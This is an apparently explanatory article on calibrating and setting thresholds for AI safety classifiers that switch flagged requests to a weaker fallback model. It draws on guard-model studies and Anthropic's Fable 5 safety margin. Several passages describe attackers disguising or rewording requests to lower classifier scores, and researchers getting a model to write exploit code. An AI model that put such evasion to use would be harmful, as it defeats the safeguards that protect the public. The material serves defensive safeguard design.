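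To check calibration, we group test requests by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its requests that are harmful. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 requests, half of them harmful.

| Average score | Requests | Harmful | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

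A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the score. A calibrated classifier's points would lie on the diagonal. Here they lie above it at low scores and below it at high scores, so the classifier is overconfident in both directions. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the score and the observed share, weighted by the number of requests in each group: 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.14, or 14%. Studies of guard models (classifiers that check text for harmful content) usually group requests by the model's confidence in its chosen label instead, which gives the same ECE here.

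Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with a single number, T. It converts a score s into log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), divides by T, and converts the result back into a score. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. In the table, a T of 2.1 works well. A score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by 2.1 gives 1.40, which converts back to a score of 0.80. In the same way, 0.70 becomes 0.60, 0.30 becomes 0.40, and 0.05 becomes 0.20, so the gaps nearly disappear.

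Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5 and doesn't change the order of the scores. *From Detection to Decision* finds that it therefore changes no decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Other thresholds must be adjusted along with the scores. If the threshold in the example were 0.9 and the provider forgot to change it, the 400 highest-scoring requests would all stop triggering the classifier.

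Platt scaling also adds an offset, so the new log-odds are a × (old log-odds) + b. The offset can correct scores that are all too high, which temperature scaling can't do because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a series of steps that never go down. If 40% of requests in one group were harmful and 35% in the group with the next-highest scores, and the groups were the same size, it would give both 37.5%. It can correct a distortion of any shape, but it needs more data and erases some differences between scores. *ConformalGuard* (2026) cautions that neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression guarantees a particular false-alarm rate, and that T can overfit the validation data.

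### How well calibrated guard models are

Published guard models are often badly calibrated, even when they classify well. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for models' responses, and most of the errors came from overconfidence. On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 score (which combines recall and precision) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%.

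Temperature scaling helped little in that study. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, while the error of the model that had scored best on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The method worked much better in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), where it cut the calibration error of six general-purpose language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. A likely reason is that Hu fitted T on half of the test items and measured the error on the other half, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted it on one dataset and applied it to all the others. A provider whose traffic changes after calibration is closer to Liu and colleagues' situation.

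A low ECE doesn't make a model a good classifier. The best-calibrated model in Hu's main ranking, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of harmful items. An ECE averaged over harmful and benign items can also hide very poor calibration on one of the two groups. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, and nearly all requests to a real service are benign.

Newer guards can be better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 8.75% for its own guard model. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a label-only guard with an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. It also examines a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, by which point 99.8% of its scores are almost exactly 0 or 1. This leaves hardly any room to adjust the threshold, and limiting false alarms to 1% left the guard with only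 about a tenth of its recall. None of these figures describe Anthropic's or OpenAI's production classifiers, for which neither company seems to have published calibration results.

### Correcting for rare harm

Even a perfectly calibrated score is only right for the mix of requests on which the developers calibrated it. Test sets are often half harmful, while real traffic is almost entirely benign. To correct for this, we convert the score to odds and multiply:

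odds in use = odds in the test set × (prior odds in use / prior odds in the test set)

The prior odds are the number of harmful requests for each benign one, before looking at any score. In a balanced test set, they are 1. In the imaginary service described earlier, 1 request in 10,000 was harmful, so the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, which become 1/9,999 after the correction, or a probability of 1 in 10,000. This is the same as the probability before scoring, because a score of 0.5 on a balanced test set provides no evidence either way.

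Higher scores shrink as well. A calibrated score of 0.99 has odds of 99, which become 99/9,999, or a probability of just under 1%. A request is more likely harmful than not only if its test-set score is above 0.9999. Very few guard models have reliable scores that close to 1. If a model rounds a score to exactly 1, the correction fails because the odds are infinite and multiplying them leaves them infinite.

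The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, since it adds the same amount to every request's log-odds. It also assumes that only the proportion of harmful requests changes, but the harmful and benign requests themselves often differ from those in the test. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected caught 91.4% of short attacks. It raised false alarms on 6.7% of benign security requests written to resemble attacks, but on only 0.7% of ordinary ones. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, about 0.14% of flagged requests would be harmful at the first false-alarm rate, and 1.3% at the second. A test set full of difficult benign cases would thus make a flag look about ten times less likely to be correct than it would be on ordinary traffic.

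Calibrating on the service's own traffic avoids this mismatch, but someone has to label enough of it. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one harmful request on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

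## Setting the threshold from costs and base rates

A provider can make two kinds of mistake at any threshold. It can let the strong model answer a harmful request, or it can send a benign request to the fallback model. If the provider can say how bad each mistake is, decision theory gives a formula for the best threshold.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a particular request is harmful, given its score. Three costs matter:

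- S is the harm if the strong model answers a harmful request.
- W is the harm if the fallback model answers it.
- D is the loss to a benign user whose request goes to the fallback model.

A benign request that the strong model answers costs nothing. The expected cost of letting the strong model answer is therefore p × S, and the expected cost of switching is p × W + (1 − p) × D. Switching is cheaper when

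p × S > p × W + (1 − p) × D

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (D + S − W) > D, so the provider should switch when

p > D / (D + S − W)

If S is 1,000 times D and W is zero, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A request that is 99% likely to be benign should still go to the fallback model, because a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is worse than a 99% chance of losing 1.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for choosing between two actions when there are two states of the world, and applies it to a bank approving or refusing credit card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance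 of fraud exceeds 3.8%, but a $100 payment only once it exceeds 15.5%. By the same reasoning, a provider would want a lower threshold for biological weapons than for minor hacking.

The formula uses only the difference between S and W, which is the strong model's uplift over the fallback model. Elkan warns that people easily measure costs from different baselines without noticing. If a provider measured S against a world with no AI and W against a world with search engines and public models, the difference would not measure that uplift.

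The formula also needs calibrated probabilities, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out, and not scores that merely rank requests.

### Chow's reject rule

The cost rule resembles one from pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a system that may decline to classify an input, such as a machine that passes illegible handwriting to a clerk. The system should abstain when the expected cost of its best guess exceeds the cost of abstaining. With two classes, an error cost of 1 and an abstention cost of c, it abstains whenever p lies between c and 1 − c, according to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). If c is 0.2, the system classifies an input only when it is more than 80% sure.

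Switching to the weaker model corresponds to abstaining in Chow's rule. Chow's abstention cost is fixed, but the cost of switching is W for a harmful request and D for a benign one. If W and D were equal, the two rules would be the same, and the provider would switch whenever p × S exceeded D.

Chow's two-class rule has two cut-offs and the fallback rule has one, because the provider so far has only two options. A second cut-off appears once it can also block the request, and it follows from the earlier comparison between fallback and a block. If R is the loss to a benign user who gets no answer at all, blocking is cheaper when

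p × W > (1 − p) × (R − D)

If D = 1, R = 10, S = 12,000 and W = 100, the strong model should answer when p is below about 0.008%, the fallback model should answer when p is between that and 8.3%, and the provider should block anything higher.

### Three thresholds compared

Few classifiers produce trustworthy probabilities as small as 0.008%. A provider can instead compare thresholds by the mistakes each one causes. The table uses the same imaginary service, with 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Threshold B has the 95% recall and 1% false-alarm rate used so far, threshold A is higher, and threshold C is lower.

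| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| B | 95% | 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 |
| C | 99% | 5% | 99 | 1 | 49,995 |

Moving from A to B catches 15 more harmful requests and causes about 9,000 more false alarms, or about 600 for each extra catch. Each catch reduces the total loss by S − W and each false alarm adds D, so the move is worthwhile if S − W is more than about 600 times D. Moving from B to C catches only 4 more harmful requests and causes about 40,000 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if S − W is more than about 10,000 times D.

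Of the 40,000 requests that score between B and C, 4 are harmful, or 1 in 10,000, the same proportion as in the service's overall traffic. A provider that chooses C therefore also switches requests that are no more likely than average to be harmful, which can still be right if the harm is grave enough. Switching every request would catch the one remaining harmful request but add 950,000 false alarms. This is worthwhile only if S − W exceeds 950,000 times D, and it amounts to not releasing the strong model.

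These break-even figures depend on how rare harmful requests are. If the service received 10 harmful requests instead of 100, the figures would rise to about 6,000 and 100,000. Among accounts with a suspicious history, 1 request in 1,000 might be harmful, and the figures would fall to about 60 and 1,000. This supports OpenAI's practice of being stricter with accounts that seem risky.

Rare harm also limits older alarm systems. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention to them. Fallback avoids this problem because nobody has to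 respond to each switch. If D is small, the provider can therefore accept a very low share of correct switches. The problem returns if staff have to review flags before restricting an account.

### How the fallback model changes the threshold

The quality of the fallback model affects both D and W. In the next table, S stays at 12,000, and harms and losses are in units of the loss from one switch to a good fallback model. The total adds the harm from all 100 harmful requests to the losses from all the false alarms.

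| What happens to a flagged request | D | W | (S − W) / D | Best threshold | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 10 | 0 | 1,200 | B | 160,000 |
| Good fallback model with no uplift | 1 | 0 | 12,000 | C | 62,000 |
| Fallback model with half the strong model's uplift | 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 | B | 640,000 |
| Fallback model with nearly all of it | 1 | 11,500 | 500 | A | 1,161,000 |

With a good fallback model, the provider can justify threshold C even though it flags five times as many benign requests as B. The total cost is well below that of blocking at B, because each false alarm does a tenth as much damage and the lower threshold catches four more harmful requests. If the fallback model annoyed users as much as a block does, D would be 10 again and the wider margin would no longer be justified.

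By contrast, a fallback model that gives attackers real help raises the best threshold, because each switch prevents less harm even though the requests are just as dangerous. At threshold A, the provider's total cost would be about seven times that of a block, but the provider might conclude that the safeguard was working well because it would see few false alarms and complaints.

That comparison assumes that attackers can't select the fallback model themselves. If they can, blocking flagged requests doesn't stop them from getting that model's help, and the provider's mistake was releasing it without better safeguards.

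### Anthropic's safety margin

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are likely benign. It calls this band the safety margin, and a request has to look "very clearly safe" to stay out of it.

The cost rule produces such a band without any extra caution. When S − W is 1,000 times D, most requests near the threshold are benign, but switching them is still the right decision. Anthropic's reasons for varying the size of the band also fit the formula. Anthropic made the band much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and chose a wide one for Fable 5.1 because of that model's greater cyber capability. Fable 5.1's classifiers are still more likely to fire than Opus 5's. Both models send flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so W is about the same for each, but S is higher for Fable 5.1.

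Another of Anthropic's reasons is that attackers disguise their requests. Suppose a disguise lowers an exploit request's score from 0.9 to 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 would let it through, but a threshold of 0.5 would still catch it. The same disguise might get a milder request past the lower threshold by reducing its score from 0.55 to 0.45, but what the attacker gained would probably be harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. The cost rule doesn't account for this benefit of a lower threshold if the provider estimates p from ordinary traffic, because a disguised request is more dangerous than its score suggests.

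In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, also identified these vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. S − W was therefore close to zero for these answers, and there is no reason under the cost rule to switch them to a weaker model.

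The US government nevertheless imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of the report. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using the model but couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but admitted that this classifier flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Preventing those particular answers did not by itself justify the extra flags. The change makes more sense if the provider also counts the risk of having to withdraw the model again, which S leaves out when it covers only harm to the public.

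The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends Anthropic's decision to accept false alarms in order to release earlier. It argues that the practical alternative to being sent back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus 100% of the time. That is a good argument for launching with a wide margin, but it doesn't settle how wide. A provider that is ready to launch at C could also launch at B, so it still has to justify C's extra 40,000 false alarms.

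Anthropic hasn't published values for S, W or D, so outsiders can check only whether its choices move in the right direction, and they mostly do. Anthropic has also kept the wide margin after the first launch. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* still warns that many cybersecurity and biology queries go to less capable models when flagged.

### When nobody can price the harm

A provider can estimate D by asking users how much worse off a weaker answer left them. Estimating S for a biological weapon is much harder. Suppose an attack would do 10 billion times as much harm as one false alarm, and that one missed request in a million leads to an attack. With W at zero, S − W is 10,000 times D, on the border between B and C. If the chance is one in 100 million, S − W is only 100 times D, and A is best. If it is one in 100,000, C is clearly best. Such attacks are so rare that nobody has the data to tell which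 chance is right.

Uncertainty about S favours a lower threshold. The expected cost rises in proportion to S, so the provider should average its estimates, and the highest one dominates the average. If S is equally likely to be 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 times D, the average is about 28,000 times D and C is best. Adding a fifth estimate of 10 million times D raises the average to about 2 million times D, which would justify switching everyone. The choice then depends almost entirely on the most extreme estimate, which probably has the least evidence behind it.

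Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, say that it is sometimes "difficult or immoral" to assign costs to classification errors. They mention a shortcut that sets the cost ratio equal to the ratio of common cases to rare ones. In the running example, this would make a missed harmful request 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts B and C almost exactly level. However, the rarity of a harm does not indicate how severe it is.

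The Neyman–Pearson approach sets a threshold without requiring a judgement of how much worse one kind of error is than the other. It comes from the hypothesis tests that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in 1928 and 1933. A researcher caps the rate of one error, then makes the other as rare as possible. The cap is usually 5% by convention, according to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). For fallback, the provider fixes the recall it requires and then minimises the false-alarm rate.

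A provider might collect 200 harmful test requests and require 95% recall. It can then miss 10 requests, so it sorts all 200 by score and sets the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score. If it has several classifiers, it sets a threshold for each the same way and picks the classifier with the fewest false alarms on benign traffic. In the running example, it would pick B with a 95% requirement and C with a 99% requirement.

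This method has advantages when misuse is rare and hard to observe. Recall depends only on the harmful requests, so the provider doesn't need to know whether they make up 1 in 10,000 requests or 1 in a million. A recall target also directly controls the share of harmful requests that get through, which minimising expected cost does not, and an outside tester can check whether the provider meets it.

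However, meeting the target on test data isn't quite enough. In *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, Huang (2026) simulated classifiers fitted to reach 95% recall on their training data. Their recall on new data averaged less than 95% because the fitting had picked up chance patterns in the training data. Huang corrects for this by adjusting the threshold.

A more basic objection is that a recall target still implies a ratio of costs, which the provider leaves unstated. Feng and colleagues point out that the best Neyman–Pearson classifier also applies a cut-off to p, so every recall target corresponds to some such ratio. In the running example, a provider that insists on 99% recall is treating a missed harmful request as at least 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If harmful requests became ten times rarer, the same target would imply 100,000 times. The target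 also leaves out W, so a provider could reach 99% recall and still achieve nothing if the fallback model gave attackers the same help.

The cost rule seems more useful for ordinary cybercrime, where incidents are common and many losses have a known monetary value. For biological weapons, a recall target is easier to defend than an invented value for S. The provider should still work out the value of S that the target implies and ask whether it would be willing to state it publicly.

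### From requests to sessions

So far the calculations have treated each request separately, but people use these models in sessions. If each benign request has an independent probability f of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in n requests is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table applies this to benign sessions of 50 requests. The last column assumes that the first false alarm switches the rest of the session to the fallback model, as happens in Anthropic's apps if the user doesn't switch back.

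| Threshold | False-alarm rate per request | Sessions with at least one false alarm | Requests the fallback model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| B | 1% | 39.5% | 21.8% |
| C | 5% | 92.3% | 64.9% |

A false alarm causes a much larger loss when the switch is lasting, because D then includes every weaker answer that follows. In the running example, moving from A to B would add about 193,000 weaker answers instead of 9,000. If the longer switches caught no additional harmful requests, S − W would have to exceed nearly 13,000 times the loss from one weaker answer, instead of 600 times, for the move to be worthwhile. Long automated tasks are even more exposed, since a coding agent that makes 500 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm even at threshold A.

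Real requests aren't independent, though. A person tends to stay on one subject, and a network engineer's questions resemble an attacker's far more often than a novelist's do. The classifier may also read the whole conversation, so a passage that triggered it once can trigger it again on the next request.

This clustering reduces the number of sessions affected. Suppose each session has 50 requests, 2% of sessions involve security work, every request in them has a 50% chance of a false alarm, and no other session has any. The false-alarm rate per request is still 1%, but only 2% of sessions contain a false alarm, compared with 39.5% if false alarms were independent. The people in the security sessions lose the strong model almost entirely. If 5% of sessions fall back (Anthropic's upper limit at launch), the rate per request could be 0.1% if flags were independent, or about 5% if they were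 completely clustered.

Misses also cluster, because a disguise that works on one request will probably work on the next. If threshold A caught each harmful request independently with 80% probability, an attacker who needed five harmful answers would get all five only 0.03% of the time. With clustering, the true figure could be much closer to 20%. A provider would do better to compare thresholds on whole recorded sessions, counting the harm and the lost quality in each, than to multiply error rates from single requests.

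## Measuring the trade-off between coverage and risk

A classifier allows many thresholds besides A, B and C. To compare all of them, or two different classifiers, a provider can plot how much harm gets through against how often the strong model answers. The standard curve for this comes from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. This field goes back to Chow's reject rule.

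### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier has two parts, as El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define it. One part is an ordinary classifier. The other decides, for each input, whether to give the classifier's answer or abstain. Two numbers describe how well the pair does:

- Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers.
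- Selective risk is the average loss on the inputs it answers. If every mistake counts as 1, this is the share of answers that are wrong.

The system usually abstains when a confidence score falls below a threshold. Each threshold gives one coverage and one selective risk, and plotting these pairs gives the risk-coverage curve.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) plots these curves for image-recognition networks, using a network's score for its top answer as the confidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network's error rate was about 6.5% when it had to answer every time, 4.9% at 96% coverage and 0.9% at 79%. The choice of confidence score can matter a lot. On ImageNet, a much larger set, the top-answer score gave an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, while another score gave more than 20%.

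In fallback, abstaining means switching to the fallback model. Coverage is the share of requests that the strong model answers. An error is a harmful request that the strong model answers, however accurate the answer is, so selective risk is the share of harmful requests among those it answers. At full coverage, selective risk equals the share of harmful requests in the traffic, so a better safety classifier can lower it only when coverage is less than full.

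### Ten ranked requests

Suppose we rank ten requests by score, lowest first, and those at ranks 7 and 10 are harmful. As the provider raises the threshold, the strong model answers more of the ten, starting from rank 1.

| Requests the strong model answers | Coverage | Harmful ones among them | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1–6, or fewer | Up to 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
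| Ranks 1–7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1/7 = 0.143 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| Ranks 1–8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| Ranks 1–9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1/9 = 0.111 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| All ten | 1.0 | 2 | 2/10 = 0.2 | 2/10 = 0.2 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the selective risk column in one number, and lower is better. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) calculates it as the average selective risk over all thresholds. The first six terms are zero here, so the AURC is (0.143 + 0.125 + 0.111 + 0.2) / 10 = 0.058.

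In the selective risk column, the risk falls from 0.143 to 0.111 as coverage rises from 0.7 to 0.9, but only because the strong model answers two more benign requests, which dilute the average. It still answers the same harmful request. Coverage of 0.9 is the better choice because it avoids two false alarms, but it does not improve safety.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues avoid this in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) by dividing the misses by all requests, including those the system declined. They call the result generalised risk. In the last column of the table, it stays at 0.1 until the second harmful request gets through, and it cannot fall as coverage rises. The area under this curve (AUGRC) is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 10 = 0.05. They also give a formula that treats the curve as continuous, which produces 0.04 for the same ranking.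 The gap shrinks as the number of requests grows, but the choice of method matters on a small test set.

The two areas also weight misses differently. The harmful request at rank 7 contributes 0.048 to the AURC. At rank 1, it would have contributed 0.293, six times as much. Its contribution to the AUGRC would have risen only from 0.04 to 0.1. Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives far too much weight to a system's most confident mistakes. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking scored better on AURC because of a few confident mistakes on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

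There is little reason to penalise a safety classifier more heavily for giving a harmful request a very low score than for ranking it somewhere in the middle. Any threshold that passes most benign traffic lets the request through in both cases, so the harm is the same. A harmful label on a very low-scoring request may also be a mistake.

For fallback, AUGRC turns out to contain little that is new. If π is the share of harmful requests and A is the area under the ROC curve, the formula becomes

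AUGRC = (1 − A) × π × (1 − π) + π² / 2

In the example, A is 0.875 and π is 0.2. Safety classifiers tested on the same requests share the same π, so AUGRC ranks them in the same order as the ROC area does. AUGRC is easier to interpret because it is the share of all requests that are harmful and reach the strong model, averaged over every threshold.

### Comparing different test sets

Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because at full coverage the strong model answers every request, including the harmful ones. If the two harmful requests in the example had been at ranks 9 and 10, the AURC would have been 0.031. Geifman and colleagues subtract this best possible value and call the remainder the excess AURC, which in the example is 0.058 − 0.031 = 0.027. The excess AURC is meant for comparisons between test sets. Subtracting the best possible value doesn't affect how safety classifiers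 compare on one test set, since it is the same for all of them.

Excess AURC doesn't work very well for that purpose either. Cattelan and Silva's *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that it still depends heavily on the overall error rate, which in fallback is the share of harmful requests. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that assigns scores at random has an expected AURC of 0.0001 and an excess AURC of almost the same. This useless classifier looks far better than the ten-request ranking, whose excess AURC is 0.027. Cattelan and Silva therefore divide the excess AURC by the expected excess AURC of random scores. A perfect ranking then scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. The ten-request ranking scores 0.027 / (0.2 − 0.031), or 0.16.

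### Thresholds A, B and C on the curve

The next table shows where the three thresholds fall on the imaginary service's risk-coverage curve when 100 requests in a million are harmful. The last two columns use the same recall and false-alarm rates, but for a test set in which half the requests are harmful.

| Threshold | Coverage, service | Harmful requests per million the strong model answers | Coverage, balanced test set | Selective risk, balanced test set |
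|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching | 100% | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| A | 99.9% | 20.0 | 60% | 17% |
| B | 99.0% | 5.1 | 52% | 4.8% |
| C | 95.0% | 1.1 | 48% | 1.0% |

All three thresholds lie in roughly the last 5% of the service's curve. The strong model answers nearly everything there, so dividing the misses by answered requests gives nearly the same rate as dividing them by all requests. On the balanced test set, the same thresholds lie near the middle of the curve, and the selective risk is eight to ten thousand times as high. A curve from a balanced benchmark can help compare classifiers, but it gives almost no information about how much harm would get through in a product.

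*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out two ways to choose a threshold from the curve. A provider can limit the selective risk and choose the threshold with the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and choose the threshold with the lowest risk. Of the three thresholds, the provider would choose B if it allowed at most ten harmful requests per million answers, and A if it required at least 99.5% coverage.

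Limiting the selective risk resembles the recall requirement in the Neyman–Pearson approach, but selective risk, unlike recall, depends on the volume of benign traffic. If benign traffic doubled, threshold B would still miss five harmful requests, but the selective risk would halve. A provider with a fixed limit on selective risk could then justify a higher threshold, which would let more harmful requests through. A minimum recall, or a maximum number of misses, is a better guide to public safety.

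Selective risk is also much harder to measure than coverage. The provider can calculate coverage from its own logs. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, fallback in under 5% of sessions, puts coverage above 95% of sessions. To measure selective risk directly at threshold B, someone would have to label about 200,000 requests answered by the strong model for each miss they found.

Lowering the risk to zero may be impossible at any useful coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this for problems where the input fully determines the right label. A learner choosing among finitely many possible rules can avoid all mistakes by answering only when every rule that fits the training data agrees, and it declines a smaller share of inputs as the training data grows. But with infinitely many possible rules, as with ordinary linear classifiers, guaranteeing zero risk can require the learner to decline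 every input.

Fallback is harder still, because a developer and an intruder can send identical text, which gets the same score. For dual-use requests, the risk curve therefore reaches zero only once the provider sends the weaker model every request whose wording attackers and honest users share.

### When one area figure misleads

AURC and AUGRC average over all thresholds, but a provider would only consider thresholds near full coverage. When harm is rare, thresholds the provider would never use can dominate the result.

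At threshold C, the imaginary service misses one harmful request. Suppose this request ranked 1,000th out of a million by score instead of 500,000th. The misses and false alarms at A, B and C would stay the same. But if the other 99 harmful requests are spread evenly between the thresholds, the AURC would rise from about 0.9 to 7.2 in a million, and the AUGRC from 0.75 to 1.25 in a million. A provider choosing between two classifiers by AURC could therefore reject one because its AURC was nearly eight times as high, even though both performed identically at every threshold worth considering.

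Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC when part of the coverage range is irrelevant. Between 95% and 100% coverage, the service's average generalised risk is about six misses per million requests, regardless of where the one low-scoring request ranks. Another option is to report the risk at a few fixed coverage levels. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies abstention in scientific reasoning, gives the risk at 80% and 90% coverage alongside AURC. For fallback, 95%, 99% and 99.9% would be more useful.

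Recent work on guard models shows that this problem also occurs with real data. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) considers services whose staff aren't allowed to read users' prompts and so can't check whether a guard's decisions are right. A separate model is trained to estimate the probability that each decision is correct, and the system abstains when the estimate is low. The paper counts any wrong decision by the guard as an error, including a false alarm, so its curves don't measure the same thing as a fallback provider's.

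Faulkner and colleagues tested three guards on 13 datasets, each time leaving the test dataset out of the training data. The best estimators reduced AURC from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. With errors limited to 10%, the system could keep 24% to 36% of the guards' decisions. To protect privacy, one estimator received only a scrambled fingerprint of each prompt. It reduced AURC by 18% to 35%, but at the same 10% limit the system could keep only 14.4% of one guard's decisions and less than 2% of the other two's. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on AURC alone.

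Hu's benchmark also counts both kinds of error in AURC. Qwen2.5-32B had the best AURC of the six general-purpose models, at 0.048, and OLMo-2-7B had the second worst, at 0.246. But Hu found that OLMo was the best choice when at most 5% of content was harmful and both kinds of error were weighted equally. When harmful content is rare, nearly all errors are false alarms, and OLMo flagged 9.8% of benign items, compared with 18.6% for Qwen.

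OLMo's high miss rate would still make it a poor safety classifier. If 1% of requests were harmful, Qwen would be the better choice once a miss was more than about 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and for serious misuse the ratio is surely much higher. The AURC doesn't show this because it doesn't account for how bad each kind of mistake is, and it depends on the test set's share of harmful items.

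### What the curve leaves out

Selective classification assumes that nothing further happens after the system abstains. In fallback, a second model then answers, and its answer may help an attacker or disappoint an honest user. Selective risk includes neither outcome. The table below shows how much this can matter, giving the remaining harm as a percentage of the harm with no switching. It uses the values given earlier, with a harm of 12,000 when the strong model answers a harmful request.

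| Fallback model | A (0.1% of requests switched) | B (1.0%) | C (5.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Half the strong model's uplift | 60% | 52.5% | 50.5% |
| Nearly all of it | 96.7% | 96.0% | 95.9% |

The risk-coverage curve is identical in all three rows, because the classifier and the traffic are the same. With a fallback model that has half the uplift, most of the remaining harm at B comes from requests that the classifier caught. (As before, the last two rows assume that attackers can't select the fallback model themselves.)

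The usual curve also treats every miss alike. Suppose the request at rank 7 in the ten-request example asks for ransomware and the one at rank 10 asks how to guess a friend's password. Swapping them would leave the curve unchanged, even though at coverage 0.9 the strong model would then help with the password instead of the ransomware. El-Yaniv and Wiener's definition allows some mistakes to have a larger loss than others. If the ransomware counts as 100 and the password as 1, the selective risk at coverage 0.9 is 11.1 before the swap and 0.11 after it. These weights are hard to choose, and a provider that can't assign a number to the harm of a biological weapon for the cost rule can't assign one here either.

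The strong model can also answer part of a request before the classifier fires, and that part may already contain the dangerous information. *LEMON* (2026) describes a way to measure systems that stop a language model mid-answer the first time its confidence falls below a threshold. It defines coverage as the share of tokens the system lets through, and it counts wrong tokens, such as hallucinations, as mistakes. A fallback provider could adapt this method by counting the harmful detail that reaches the user before the switch.

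Finally, the curve describes a fixed set of requests, but users change their requests in response to the switch. The adversary in El-Yaniv and Wiener's theory chooses the hardest possible mix of inputs, but only once, and the inputs then arrive at random from that mix. A real attacker who sees a notice that the model has changed can reword the request and try again until the score is low enough. Honest users may also rephrase, or take their security work elsewhere. After a few months, the curve may no longer describe current traffic.

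### Learning to defer

Learning to defer, as Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) call it in *Predict Responsibly*, extends selective classification to cases where someone else decides after the system abstains. The model either makes a prediction or passes the case to a second decision-maker, such as a doctor or a judge. The system's loss is the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus the second decision-maker's loss on the cases it passes on. Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach, with a fixed penalty for each abstention, is the special case in which the second decision-maker's loss is always the same.

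They give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on tumours without pigment. If a doctor is even worse at recognising those tumours, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty, although the ordinary advice would be to abstain and let the doctor decide.

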